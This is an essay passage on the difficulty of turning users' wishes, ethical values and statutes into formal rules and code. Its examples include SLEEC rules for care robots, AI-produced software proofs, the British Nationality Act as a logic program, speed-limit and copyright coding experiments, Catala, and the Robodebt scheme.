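Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found the target every time, using ten initial traces and an average of about six further questions, with up to 5.1 million candidates. But the user was simulated by a program that never made mistakes. Each answer permanently removes every formula that conflicts with it, so one mistake can remove the right formula. If a real user misjudged one trace in twenty, she would have a 44 per cent chance of judging all 16 correctly. In the kidney experiments, people changed their answers more often than one time in twenty.

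The guarantee also requires the right formula to be among the candidates. The tests assumed that the program knew the target formula's size to within one symbol, but nobody could know the size of the formula that expresses the user's wishes. Roy and Huang therefore add a final check on fresh traces, drawn at random. A formula that disagreed with the user on more than 1 per cent of such traces would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks. This bound is useful, but judging 300 traces is a lot of work for a frail woman. And if only one trace in a thousand includes a fall, a formula could be wrong about every fall and still pass easily.

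### Satisfying a formula by doing nothing

A formula can also hold because the situation it covers never arises, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the robot must call for help within four minutes of a serious event, but a broken sensor prevents it from ever classifying an event as serious. The robot then satisfies the formula even if it does nothing while its user chokes.

Experts can miss gaps in a formal specification. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected specification also required every element found in both arrays to appear in the result.

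An automated check found the fault. It starts with an input and its correct output, changes the output to make it wrong, and tests whether the specification rejects the result. The robot's designers could do the same with a scenario the user has approved, in which she chokes and the robot calls for help. If they delete the call and the formula still holds, it doesn't require the robot to call. The standing rule would fail this check. A formula that requires a call but defines "serious" as a heart rate above 120 would pass if her pulse reached 130 while she choked. To find the fault in that definition, the designers would also have to try a case like a broken hip with a steady pulse. As Lahiri notes, the changes have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems actually make.

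### When proofs become cheap

These weaknesses matter more now that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann notes that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trusted program will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. No such program can reject a specification that misstates what the user wants. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) judges that AI has now made formal verification mainstream, but says that calling a system formally verified doesn't give him much confidence that it is correct.

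The largest example so far is a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

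The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. Software converted these tests into formal statements about all inputs up to 64 megabytes, and Claude proved the statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show that when data enters a library at one of 239 specified points, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a programmer's check in the code). The proofs assume that the mathematical model of the processor and operating system is accurate.

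Nobody had to ask the libraries' users what they valued, because hardly anyone wants software to crash. But the proofs don't establish that a library returns the right answer unless an assertion covers the result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses the remaining kind of fault, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. Such faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A robot can break an implicit rule without crashing, for example by phoning a neighbour about a dripping tap without asking.

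Claude also proved a more demanding property, that the Linux kernel's version of a compression algorithm called zlib conforms to its published standard. Engineers who doubt the formal version can check it against that standard, whereas the robot's designers can check theirs only against the user's one sentence and anything else she tells them.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had a model formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't prove the code correct. Like Kleppmann and ARIA, they think the hard part is now getting the specification and its assumptions right.

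## Turning value statements into rules with exceptions

The care robot's user gave the robot's designers a sentence about phone calls. Designers often start from something vaguer, such as a code of ethics that requires respect for autonomy, and have to work out what a robot in someone's kitchen must do to comply.

In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) divides this work into three levels, which he calls a values hierarchy. General values such as privacy or beauty are at the top, norms for a particular context are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. For the care robot, autonomy might lead to the norm that the robot shouldn't involve other people against its user's wishes, and this norm might lead to the requirement that it ask her before phoning anyone. Designers can also work upwards by asking what an existing requirement is for.

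Each step down is a judgment, because the level above doesn't logically imply the level below. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If privacy means that data goes only where people find it fitting, for instance to their doctor but not to their employer, the designers have to establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app. Someone who reads only the finished requirements may not realise that anybody chose between these views.

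Van de Poel argues that when two values conflict in a design, designers can use this freedom to try other adequate specifications of them until they find compatible requirements. The risk is that they will settle on whichever specification is easiest to build. He also says designers shouldn't accept the values people express uncritically, because people can care about things that have no moral worth, such as treating others differently because of their race. He suggests that the people involved examine their values together. They may therefore deliberately discard some of those values before anyone writes a rule.

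### From autonomy to assent

The SLEEC rule language belongs to a longer method, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to capture. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate it with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help if she falls. The method has five stages:

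1. Engineers list the robot's capabilities. Some are events, such as detecting a person on the floor. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others choose the principles that matter and find a proxy for each, which is something the robot can act on in place of the principle. For autonomy, the proxy is assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. They then write rules that use these capabilities.
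3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails that restrict what it does while it is running.
5. Software verifies that the robot's design obeys the rules.

A typical rule reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". If several defeaters (the "unless" clauses) apply at once, the outermost one determines the response. If that defeater has no response, the rule doesn't apply. The nesting therefore sets priorities between exceptions without numbers.

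The published rules for ALMI are these:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, in which case RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | humanAssents is false, in which case no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

The translation reduces autonomy to R3, which covers only whether the person agrees to a call to emergency support. A person who values her autonomy may also want to decide whom the robot calls, to hear its reasons, or to be left alone for an hour. Even a clear refusal has effect for only four minutes, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call.

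She may also be unable to take back her refusal. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a logical meaning under which only the answer at the moment of the trigger counts. If she refuses when she falls and begs for an ambulance two minutes later, a robot that follows R3 to the letter has to wait another two minutes.

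### A fall during a fire

Calinescu and colleagues use R2 and R3 to show how rules can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot must break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5 and can obey both by calling just after minute 4. With the times in the table, the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall.

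The paper's discussion of this example doesn't match its table. In the discussion, R3's ban lasts three minutes and conflicts with R2 if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But a three-minute ban would conflict with R2 only if the alarm sounded within the first minute. The paper also doesn't explain where any of the time limits came from. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example an earlier version of the rules, which gives the robot 300 seconds to call after a smoke alarm instead of two minutes.

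Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. That works if the fall comes first, because the robot always has at least a minute left to call. But suppose the alarm comes first, and the robot hasn't yet called when the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. R2 now requires a call within 30 seconds, but the revised rule forbids one for 60. This is still a conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition. The running robot's guardrails deal with it by giving the smoke alarm priority. That is sensible, but the priority doesn't appear in the rules the stakeholders are supposed to review.

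The shorter ban also applies when there is no fire. A user who falls and says no to a call is now protected from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four, because of a conflict that arises only during a fire. Giving fire alarms priority in the rules themselves would have kept the four-minute ban.

A different check showed that R3 doesn't provide for an unconscious user. She can't assent, so the ban applies to her, and nothing requires a call once the ban ends. The revised rule bans the call only if she is responsive and doesn't assent. ALMI therefore needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. The revision brings the rule close to policy B, the care robot user's favourite, but it conflicts with a strict reading of the panel's verdict, under which silence doesn't count as consent.

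### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues define the faults in terms of traces, where L(R) is the set of traces that obey every rule in the set R. Software translates the rules into first-order logic and searches for traces that reveal a fault. The examples below concern a robot that helps people dress.

| Fault | Formal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No trace in L(R) triggers rule r | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
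| Redundancy | L(R without r) ⊆ L(R) | A rule allows 30 minutes to open the curtains, but others already make the robot do it within 20 |
| Over-restrictiveness | L(R) ∩ L(purpose) = ∅ | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but the rules make it call support within 10 and leave within another 15 |
| Insufficiency | L(R) ∩ L(concern) ≠ ∅ | The robot must open the curtains on request "unless underDressed", but nothing forbids it to open them while the user is undressed |

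The conflict in the table occurs every time the rule is triggered. ALMI's conflict is situational, meaning the robot can reach a point where it has not yet broken a rule but will break one whatever it does next. The software's method for finding situational conflicts gives no false alarms but misses some kinds.

Feng and colleagues tested the software on nine systems, including ALMI, a forest-monitoring drone and a hospital triage system. They wrote 233 rules with 111 defeaters and found 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. The dressing robot had 39 defeaters for 31 rules, while a system that monitors drivers' attention had 3 for 28. The rules came from eight stakeholders: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All eight were co-authors of the paper but had not developed the software. The list doesn't include a patient or anyone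 else who would live with one of these robots.

Kolyakov and colleagues describe what seems to be the same exercise, with 233 rules and eight stakeholders, but they count 40 faults and don't explain the difference. They also report complaints that the software didn't point out typing errors or undefined events, so people had to guess what was wrong. Its diagnoses also listed every measure at every moment, and most were irrelevant. An improved version shows only the relevant ones. All four people who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one, although they used a different set of rules with each version and the new one also autocompleted their typing.

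Language models can also help people repair faulty rules. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology sets of four rules with deliberate faults. Working by hand, each group fixed two of the four rules in 25 minutes. With a language model to explain the faults and suggest repairs, each group fixed all four, and one group did so in half the time. But the researchers measured how quickly the groups reached a set of rules without conflicts, and the model could suggest deleting a rule. A group could therefore resolve a conflict by dropping something a stakeholder cared about, and the results wouldn't show it.

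### Faults outside the rules

The software can find a rule set insufficient or over-restrictive only by comparing it with concerns and purposes that somebody has written down. It found the problem with the unconscious user because the robot's written purpose included helping such people. If nobody had written that purpose down, R3 would have passed this check.

The software also can't check whether a proxy captures the value it stands for. ALMI's intended users have mild cognitive impairments. One of them might refuse an ambulance because she is confused and doesn't realise she is hurt. Another might agree to one to avoid arguing with a machine. The robot would follow the revised R3 correctly in both cases, and no check would report a fault, because the rules mention assent but not autonomy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how standard logic software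 can reason with these rules. It leaves the ethical considerations to the elicitation stage and adds that a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system "remains essential".

Removing a redundant rule can cause a less obvious loss. Feng and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary rules to make review easier, and note that a social norm about privacy may overlap with a legal duty to protect data. Suppose the designers delete the rule based on the law because a stricter rule about manners already covers it. The robot behaves exactly as before. But if a later team decides the manners rule is old-fashioned and relaxes it, the robot may start breaking the law, and the team couldn't tell this from the remaining rules.

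### Reasons that drop out of the rules

Engineers could prevent this by recording where each rule came from. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* does so in a goal model, which links what the system should achieve to the tasks that achieve it. Its main example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. For each ethical goal, the engineers record the source (such as data-protection law), the principle, the proxy and the value it adds, along with the events and conditions that make the goal precise.

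Software then generates the SLEEC rules from templates that hold only events, conditions and time limits. The source, principle, proxy and added value remain in the goal model, so lawyers and doctors who review the rules also need that model to see why a rule exists.

The precise version of a goal can also differ from the one in words. One goal is to "restrict monitoring to patient-authorized vital signs only". Its formula forbids the system to use an unauthorised sensor if the patient's consent status is "full". If she has given only partial consent, the formula forbids nothing, although this is when she most needs the restriction. (The model handles partial consent through separate tasks.)

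Those tasks led to a conflict between two rules when a patient switched to partial tracking. One required the system to stop following her vital signs outdoors, and the other required it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to negotiate a solution, with no patient taking part. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They removed the restriction on outdoor tracking and agreed instead to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. Anonymity may be a fair compromise for a patient who worries about who sees her data, but it does little for one who doesn't want to be followed on her walks.

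*HM-Req* records people's reasons, but outside the requirement itself. In its shop-floor example, the system has to track a worker's location by GPS in dangerous areas, and the worker comments, "I do not want to be identified while being tracked." Unless someone changes the requirement, the system will still track and identify the worker.

The framework's restricted English can also change the content. Of 84 requirements that the researchers hadn't used to design the language, they could express 66 fully, 15 partly and 3 not at all. In an earlier test, a requirement to count a user's steps "during the day" became one to track them "every 'single' day", because the language couldn't express a duration. The original can mean daytime only, but the new version also counts steps taken at night, such as on trips to the bathroom.

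### Workshops on a breathing app

The SLEEC papers report little of the discussion that led to each rule. A Dutch project documents this stage better, though it produced ranges of acceptable advice instead of SLEEC rules. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops about an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and recommends home care, medication or contact with a health professional.

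In a pilot workshop, three of the researchers' colleagues discussed stories about the app. They found it hard to name values and mostly gave examples. The facilitator and researchers translated these examples into ten values, including autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. The researchers chose those three values and used the literature to divide them into measurable factors such as pain, stress and social support.

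A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD then chose the factors that mattered most. They ranked these factors on a board and put coloured chips on five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level. When two factors led to different advice, the three wanted the app to follow the more cautious option.

The researchers' cards included pain but not shortness of breath, which was the most important factor for the participants. They explained that COPD patients suffer from it more often than from pain. They wrote it on a blank card and, to save time, used the scale for urgency. They thought the two overlapped closely, but the resulting thresholds are still for urgency. Without the blank card, the app's rules might have covered pain carefully and ignored breathlessness.

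The participants also agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages, because shortages shouldn't limit a patient's care. They may have meant this to hold however bad a shortage gets, or only where shortages are uncommon, as they said was true of COPD care. One participant thought the answer would be quite different for cancer. A rule that doesn't mention staffing would look the same either way, so a designer who reused it for a cancer app wouldn't know whether the participants would object.

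Ziegfeld and colleagues report in one place that another factor, lifestyle, was among the group's final three, but elsewhere that the group left it out because it resembled keeping to one's treatment, not necessarily because it mattered less. They warn against treating the three chosen factors as a rigid list of priorities and leave open how to turn such discussions into numbers for a mathematical model. Because each workshop had three participants, the results are more informative about the method than about what COPD patients want.

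### Exceptions nobody listed

Every example so far has led to another exception, and the list has no obvious end. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this objection and quote Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They concede that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and defeaters is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding them. Statutes have a similar difficulty, but a judge can interpret them after the event, while the robot has to act within minutes.

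Under their method, a team that finds a fault at any stage returns to an earlier one, as when the unconscious user led to a new capability. Engineers can also update the guardrails after deployment without fully retraining the robot. Alternatively, the team can cancel the project if the stakeholders can't agree, if a necessary capability is too expensive or impossible, or if the robot would no longer be useful once it followed the rules. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a success because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of their homes.

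The willingness to cancel is a strength, since most methods for building robots assume that one will be built. But a team cancels only because of a problem it has noticed. A rule set can pass all five stages while missing an exception that nobody has thought of, so neither response fully answers Turing's objection.

Designers can still limit the damage by choosing what happens when no exception applies. In the revised R3, the robot calls for help, so a human handles the cases the rule didn't foresee. This is probably the safer default, but if the user is stretching her back on the floor with headphones on and doesn't hear the robot's question, it will call emergency support without her consent.

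## What happens when statutes are turned into code

Programmers have been turning statutes into code for more than forty years. The care robot's designers had to get a sentence out of their user before they could translate it, whereas a statute reaches the programmer already written, debated and voted on. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) noted in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that eliciting knowledge from experts, a notorious bottleneck in building expert systems, was hardly a problem for them. Coding statutes therefore shows how much can go wrong in translation alone.

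### The British Nationality Act

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic without help from lawyers. The complete translation has about 500 rules. It uses an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) classes it as a proof of concept, and nobody used it to decide real cases.

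Section 1(1) makes a child born in the UK a citizen if either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country at the time. The first attempt at a rule for citizen parents looked roughly like this:

- X is a British citizen if
- X was born in the UK on date D,
- D is no earlier than the day the Act came into force,
- P is a parent of X, and
- P was a British citizen on D.

A second rule covers settled parents, and two more state that mothers and fathers are parents, which the Act leaves implicit. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion and prompts the user for the facts it needs, such as his date of birth and his father's name. It can also list the rules it used.

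Later sections showed this rule was too simple. Section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens if they did not become citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record how and when each person became a citizen. Section 47 lets an illegitimate child become legitimate when the parents marry. Because the Act counts a man as the father of only his legitimate children, "P is a parent of X" could become true years after the birth. The programmers had to add a date to that condition and change every rule that used it.

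The Act doesn't specify when a person covered by section 1(1) becomes a citizen, so Sergot and colleagues assumed that it happens at birth. For abandoned babies, the Act's wording pointed to the day of birth, but they chose the day someone finds the child because nobody would know the exact date of birth. They call this a reasonable approximation, and it rarely matters. But if someone finds a baby on its third day, the program applies a rule Parliament never enacted and treats the child as a non-citizen for the first two days.

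### Exceptions and unknown parents

Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, much like the defeaters in the robot's rules. Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions with negation as failure, which relies on the closed-world assumption that any statement the program can't prove is false. Under section 11, for example, many people who held an older form of citizenship became British citizens when the Act came into force, unless another subsection prevented it. The program grants them citizenship if it can't prove that the exception applies.

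The assumption breaks down for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn infant found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose nobody knows who the parents are. A program that reads every "not" as a failure to prove would reason as follows:

1. It tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It concludes that the baby does not have a qualifying parent.
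3. It takes this as proof of the contrary, so the presumption doesn't apply and the baby is not a citizen.

Parliament meant the opposite. The section distinguishes between having no evidence of a qualifying parent and having evidence that neither parent qualifies, but the simple logic represents both the same way. The programmers could have defined what would count as evidence against each parent, but they would have had to work through every route to citizenship in the Act, so they had the program prompt its user instead.

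Coding the section also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the presumption no longer holds and the child's citizenship should lapse. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and suspected that the drafters hadn't thought of it. They see such discoveries as a reason to write rules in logic before they become law.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the idea of open texture famous in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that general words have a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates or a child's toy car. Drafters cannot remove all such doubts, because they cannot foresee every case or decide in advance what the rule's purpose requires in each.

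The section on abandoned babies also has a core of clear cases, such as a two-day-old left on church steps. The tests in this table are invented, but each is the kind a programmer might write.

| Words in the section | Doubtful case | Possible test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "newborn infant" | A baby of five weeks | Under 28 days old | Not covered |
| "abandoned" | A mother leaves her baby at a hospital with a note promising to return | No parent present | Covered |
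| "found … in the United Kingdom" | A passenger finds a baby on a ferry as it docks at Dover | Ship's position at that moment | Covered |

The 28-day limit comes from a common medical definition of a newborn. A court might well adopt it too, but only after hearing about a particular baby, and it could consider that the section exists to protect children who have nobody to prove their citizenship. The programmer has to choose a number without the facts of a case or the section's purpose to guide the choice.

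Sergot and colleagues avoided such tests. The Act also uses phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", and their program repeats them in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where the Act lets the Secretary of State make an exception, a separate rule applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to make one. This preserves the open texture, but it works only because a person reads the answer and can judge what it leaves open. A care robot that finds its user on the floor has to judge for itself whether her condition is serious enough to call for help.

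### Leith's objections

In 1986 Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, attacked the Imperial College work in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. He restates his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). The 2010 paper is partisan, as Leith admits in places, and he reports that Sergot later rejected most or all of his criticisms.

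Leith's logical objection is that "if … then" doesn't mean the same thing in ordinary language as in formal logic. This is true, but it matters little for the citizenship program. In formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, which is the best-known oddity of the logical version. The program never relies on this, because it draws a conclusion only after establishing all the conditions. Leith also accuses Sergot and colleagues of misusing counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened, but they list counterfactuals among their difficulties. The Act refers to people who would have become citizens if they had not died, and the programmers had to work out what the drafters meant and write separate rules for the dead.

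Leith's stronger objection is that law is "agonistic", meaning that its content emerges from a contest between two sides. He imagines two litigants in court, each waving a printout in his own favour. Barristers told him and a colleague in interviews that they relied more on procedure, facts and knowledge of the judge than on the rules in statutes. One said you could virtually predict the result when certain judges heard the case.

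Sergot and colleagues said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Leith's argument therefore counts more against others' claims for legal expert systems than against this program. Barristers also see mostly disputed cases, while the citizenship of most babies born in Britain is never in dispute. Leith blames the enthusiasm of the 1980s partly on Hart, whose view that most law is settled made law seem ready for coding. But how much is settled varies between statutes, and programmers need to know how often they will agree about what is settled.

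### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit should be easy to turn into code. *Strict-ish liability?*, from Practical Ethics, explains that speeding is a strict-liability offence, so the driver's reasons don't matter, and a program should only have to compare the car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a robotics and law conference in 2013. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue tickets from the data. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the programmers were computer science students and that the limit was 55 miles per hour.

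One group of programmers had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a more detailed specification that had been through legal review. Everyone had the same data, but the programs' output ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. The third group's programs also varied, but less.

Much of the range comes from uncertainty about whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or consecutive readings count as one, a question raised in a passage that Slashdot quotes from the paper. If a sensor takes one reading a second and a driver speeds for ten minutes, the driver could get 600 tickets or one. Legislatures never had to define where an offence ends, because a police officer who stops a car writes one ticket. The officer may also ignore a driver who is one mile an hour over the limit, but a program does this only if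 someone writes in a tolerance.

### Lawyers coding the same sections

The students had no legal training, which might explain some of the variation. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave the task to three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on coding law. They used Defeasible Deontic Logic, which has symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and lets a coder state which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

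In the first week, each of the three coders coded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 without talking to the others. The sections allow "fair dealing" with other people's work for purposes such as research, criticism and news. In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on names for the key terms, then separately coded three different sections. Witt and colleagues measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, before and after tidying up differences in spelling, tense and format.

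| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1, no discussion | Week 2, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures overstate how far the coders disagreed about the law. Tidying raised the overlap in terms from 4 to 40 per cent in the first week without anyone changing their mind. The comparison also counts rules as different if they have the same effect but a different form, such as "if A or B, then C" and the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The benefit of the meeting is also uncertain, because the sections changed between the weeks, only three people took part, and people who have just agreed on a list of names will naturally use the same names.

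Some of the differences affect the law's meaning. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research is fair. "Shall" creates a duty, but one of the three coders coded the matters as plain facts. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print, only one coder includes the fifth matter, how much of the work someone copied, though the others may have coded it elsewhere. One coder also combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately.

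The coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk to show that a human would have to interpret them. Witt and colleagues accept that even careful code is only one interpretation, since in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that other researchers have also moved away from treating the coding of statutes as literal translation.

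### Software stricter than the law

Many scholars recommend putting lawyers and programmers on the same team. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with fifteen teams. Five were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, with both precise and open-ended provisions, into a tool that asks members of the public about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of screen activity along with the teams' conversations, messages and code.

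Even the tools from the mixed teams mostly gave incorrect legal advice and applied harsher standards than the law does. The participants didn't notice these errors, and the computer scientists were especially overconfident in their tools. Escher and colleagues attribute much of this to different habits of reasoning. Computer scientists tend to work strictly within given rules, while lawyers learn to weigh purposes and consequences, and the teams had no good way to combine the two.

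All the participants were students, and a professional team with more time and proper testing would probably do better. But harsh errors are worrying because the people they affect may never find out. Someone who reads on a website that she doesn't qualify for relief may not apply. Similar errors have reached real systems. Escher and colleagues cite Colorado's benefits software, which asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars, a term that appeared nowhere in the relevant law.

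### Languages designed for statutes

A better programming language can prevent some of these mistakes. In 2021 Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a language built around the way statutes state a general rule in one place and exceptions in another. A programmer copies in each article and writes its code beside it, so a lawyer can check them together. Each quantity, such as the amount of a benefit, has a default value and a list of exceptions. The program uses the default unless an exception applies, in which case it uses the exception's value. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

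In an ordinary programming language, the order in which a programmer happened to write the tests would decide which of the two exceptions applied, without anyone noticing. When the three researchers coded the French rules on family benefits in Catala, they found an error in the official implementation. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, a related language for French income tax. Its programs follow the structure of the tax law and are suitable for proofs of correctness.

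Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, address the same problem with a coding procedure that starts from a fragment of legal text. They argue that the step from the fragment to a rule already contains an explanation of the rule. Reviewers could then see why a rule has the form it does, which they couldn't do with the generated rules for the body-sensor network in the previous section.

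Tax and benefit law suits these languages because it already consists largely of amounts, dates and conditions. Traffic law often doesn't. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the car in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly brakes. A self-driving car needs that distance in metres. If both cars travel at speed v, the rear car takes t seconds to react and then brakes at rate b, and the front car brakes at rate c, the distance is

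d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2c

provided the rear car doesn't brake harder than the front one. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a reaction time of half a second and both cars braking at 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 15 metres. If the engineer assumes a reaction time of a second and a half, and that the rear car manages only 6 metres per second squared, it is about 64 metres. A car that keeps 15 metres may hit the one in front on a wet road, while one that keeps 64 will find other drivers constantly cutting in. The formula follows from the purpose of the rule and some physics, but the treaty doesn't say how hard the engineer should expect cars to brake. No programming language can supply those numbers, although a good one can make them easy to find and change.

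### Language models as coders

Coding law by hand is slow. By one anecdotal estimate, a proficient coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day, and many burn out. In 2025 Elias Horner, Cristinel Mateis and colleagues used language models to translate parts of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into Defeasible Deontic Logic. They reported that, with good prompts, the models' translations showed promising agreement with rules that experts had written.

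Agreement with an expert is a weak standard, though. Witt and colleagues' trained coders seldom wrote the same rule, so a model could match one expert and contradict another. Statutes are also full of exceptions, which gave language models particular trouble in Newcomb and Ochoa's tests on engineering requirements. The models' speed may be more useful for exposing interpretive choices than for replacing coders. A government department could have models code a section twenty times, then ask its lawyers about the cases on which the versions disagree, as TiCoder does with programmers.

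### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' records with tax data and demanded money from people it judged to have been overpaid. Witt and colleagues report that the scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a class-action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The judge called Robodebt a "massive failure in public administration".

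The central error was that the system often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. It did this because the tax office held annual figures, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would calculate that she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed, and bill her for benefits she had been fully entitled to. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

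As a translation, this replaced a condition in the statute with one that was easier to compute but had a different meaning. The evidence suggests that Robodebt was not mainly a failure of translation, although Witt and colleagues describe its legal errors as "inadvertently encoded". A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be tough on welfare and save money. According to that research, the developers could have followed standards from lawyers and officials but put efficiency first.

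Most of the blame therefore belongs to the people who chose the rule and kept using it. A more faithful programming language would not have stopped them, although writing the code beside the statute, as in Catala, would have made it harder to hide that no provision matched the averaging rule. The software still made the damage far worse, because it could apply one unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people before a court considered it. Officials working through the files by hand would have issued far fewer demands and might have noticed that many made no sense.

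### Who corrects the translation

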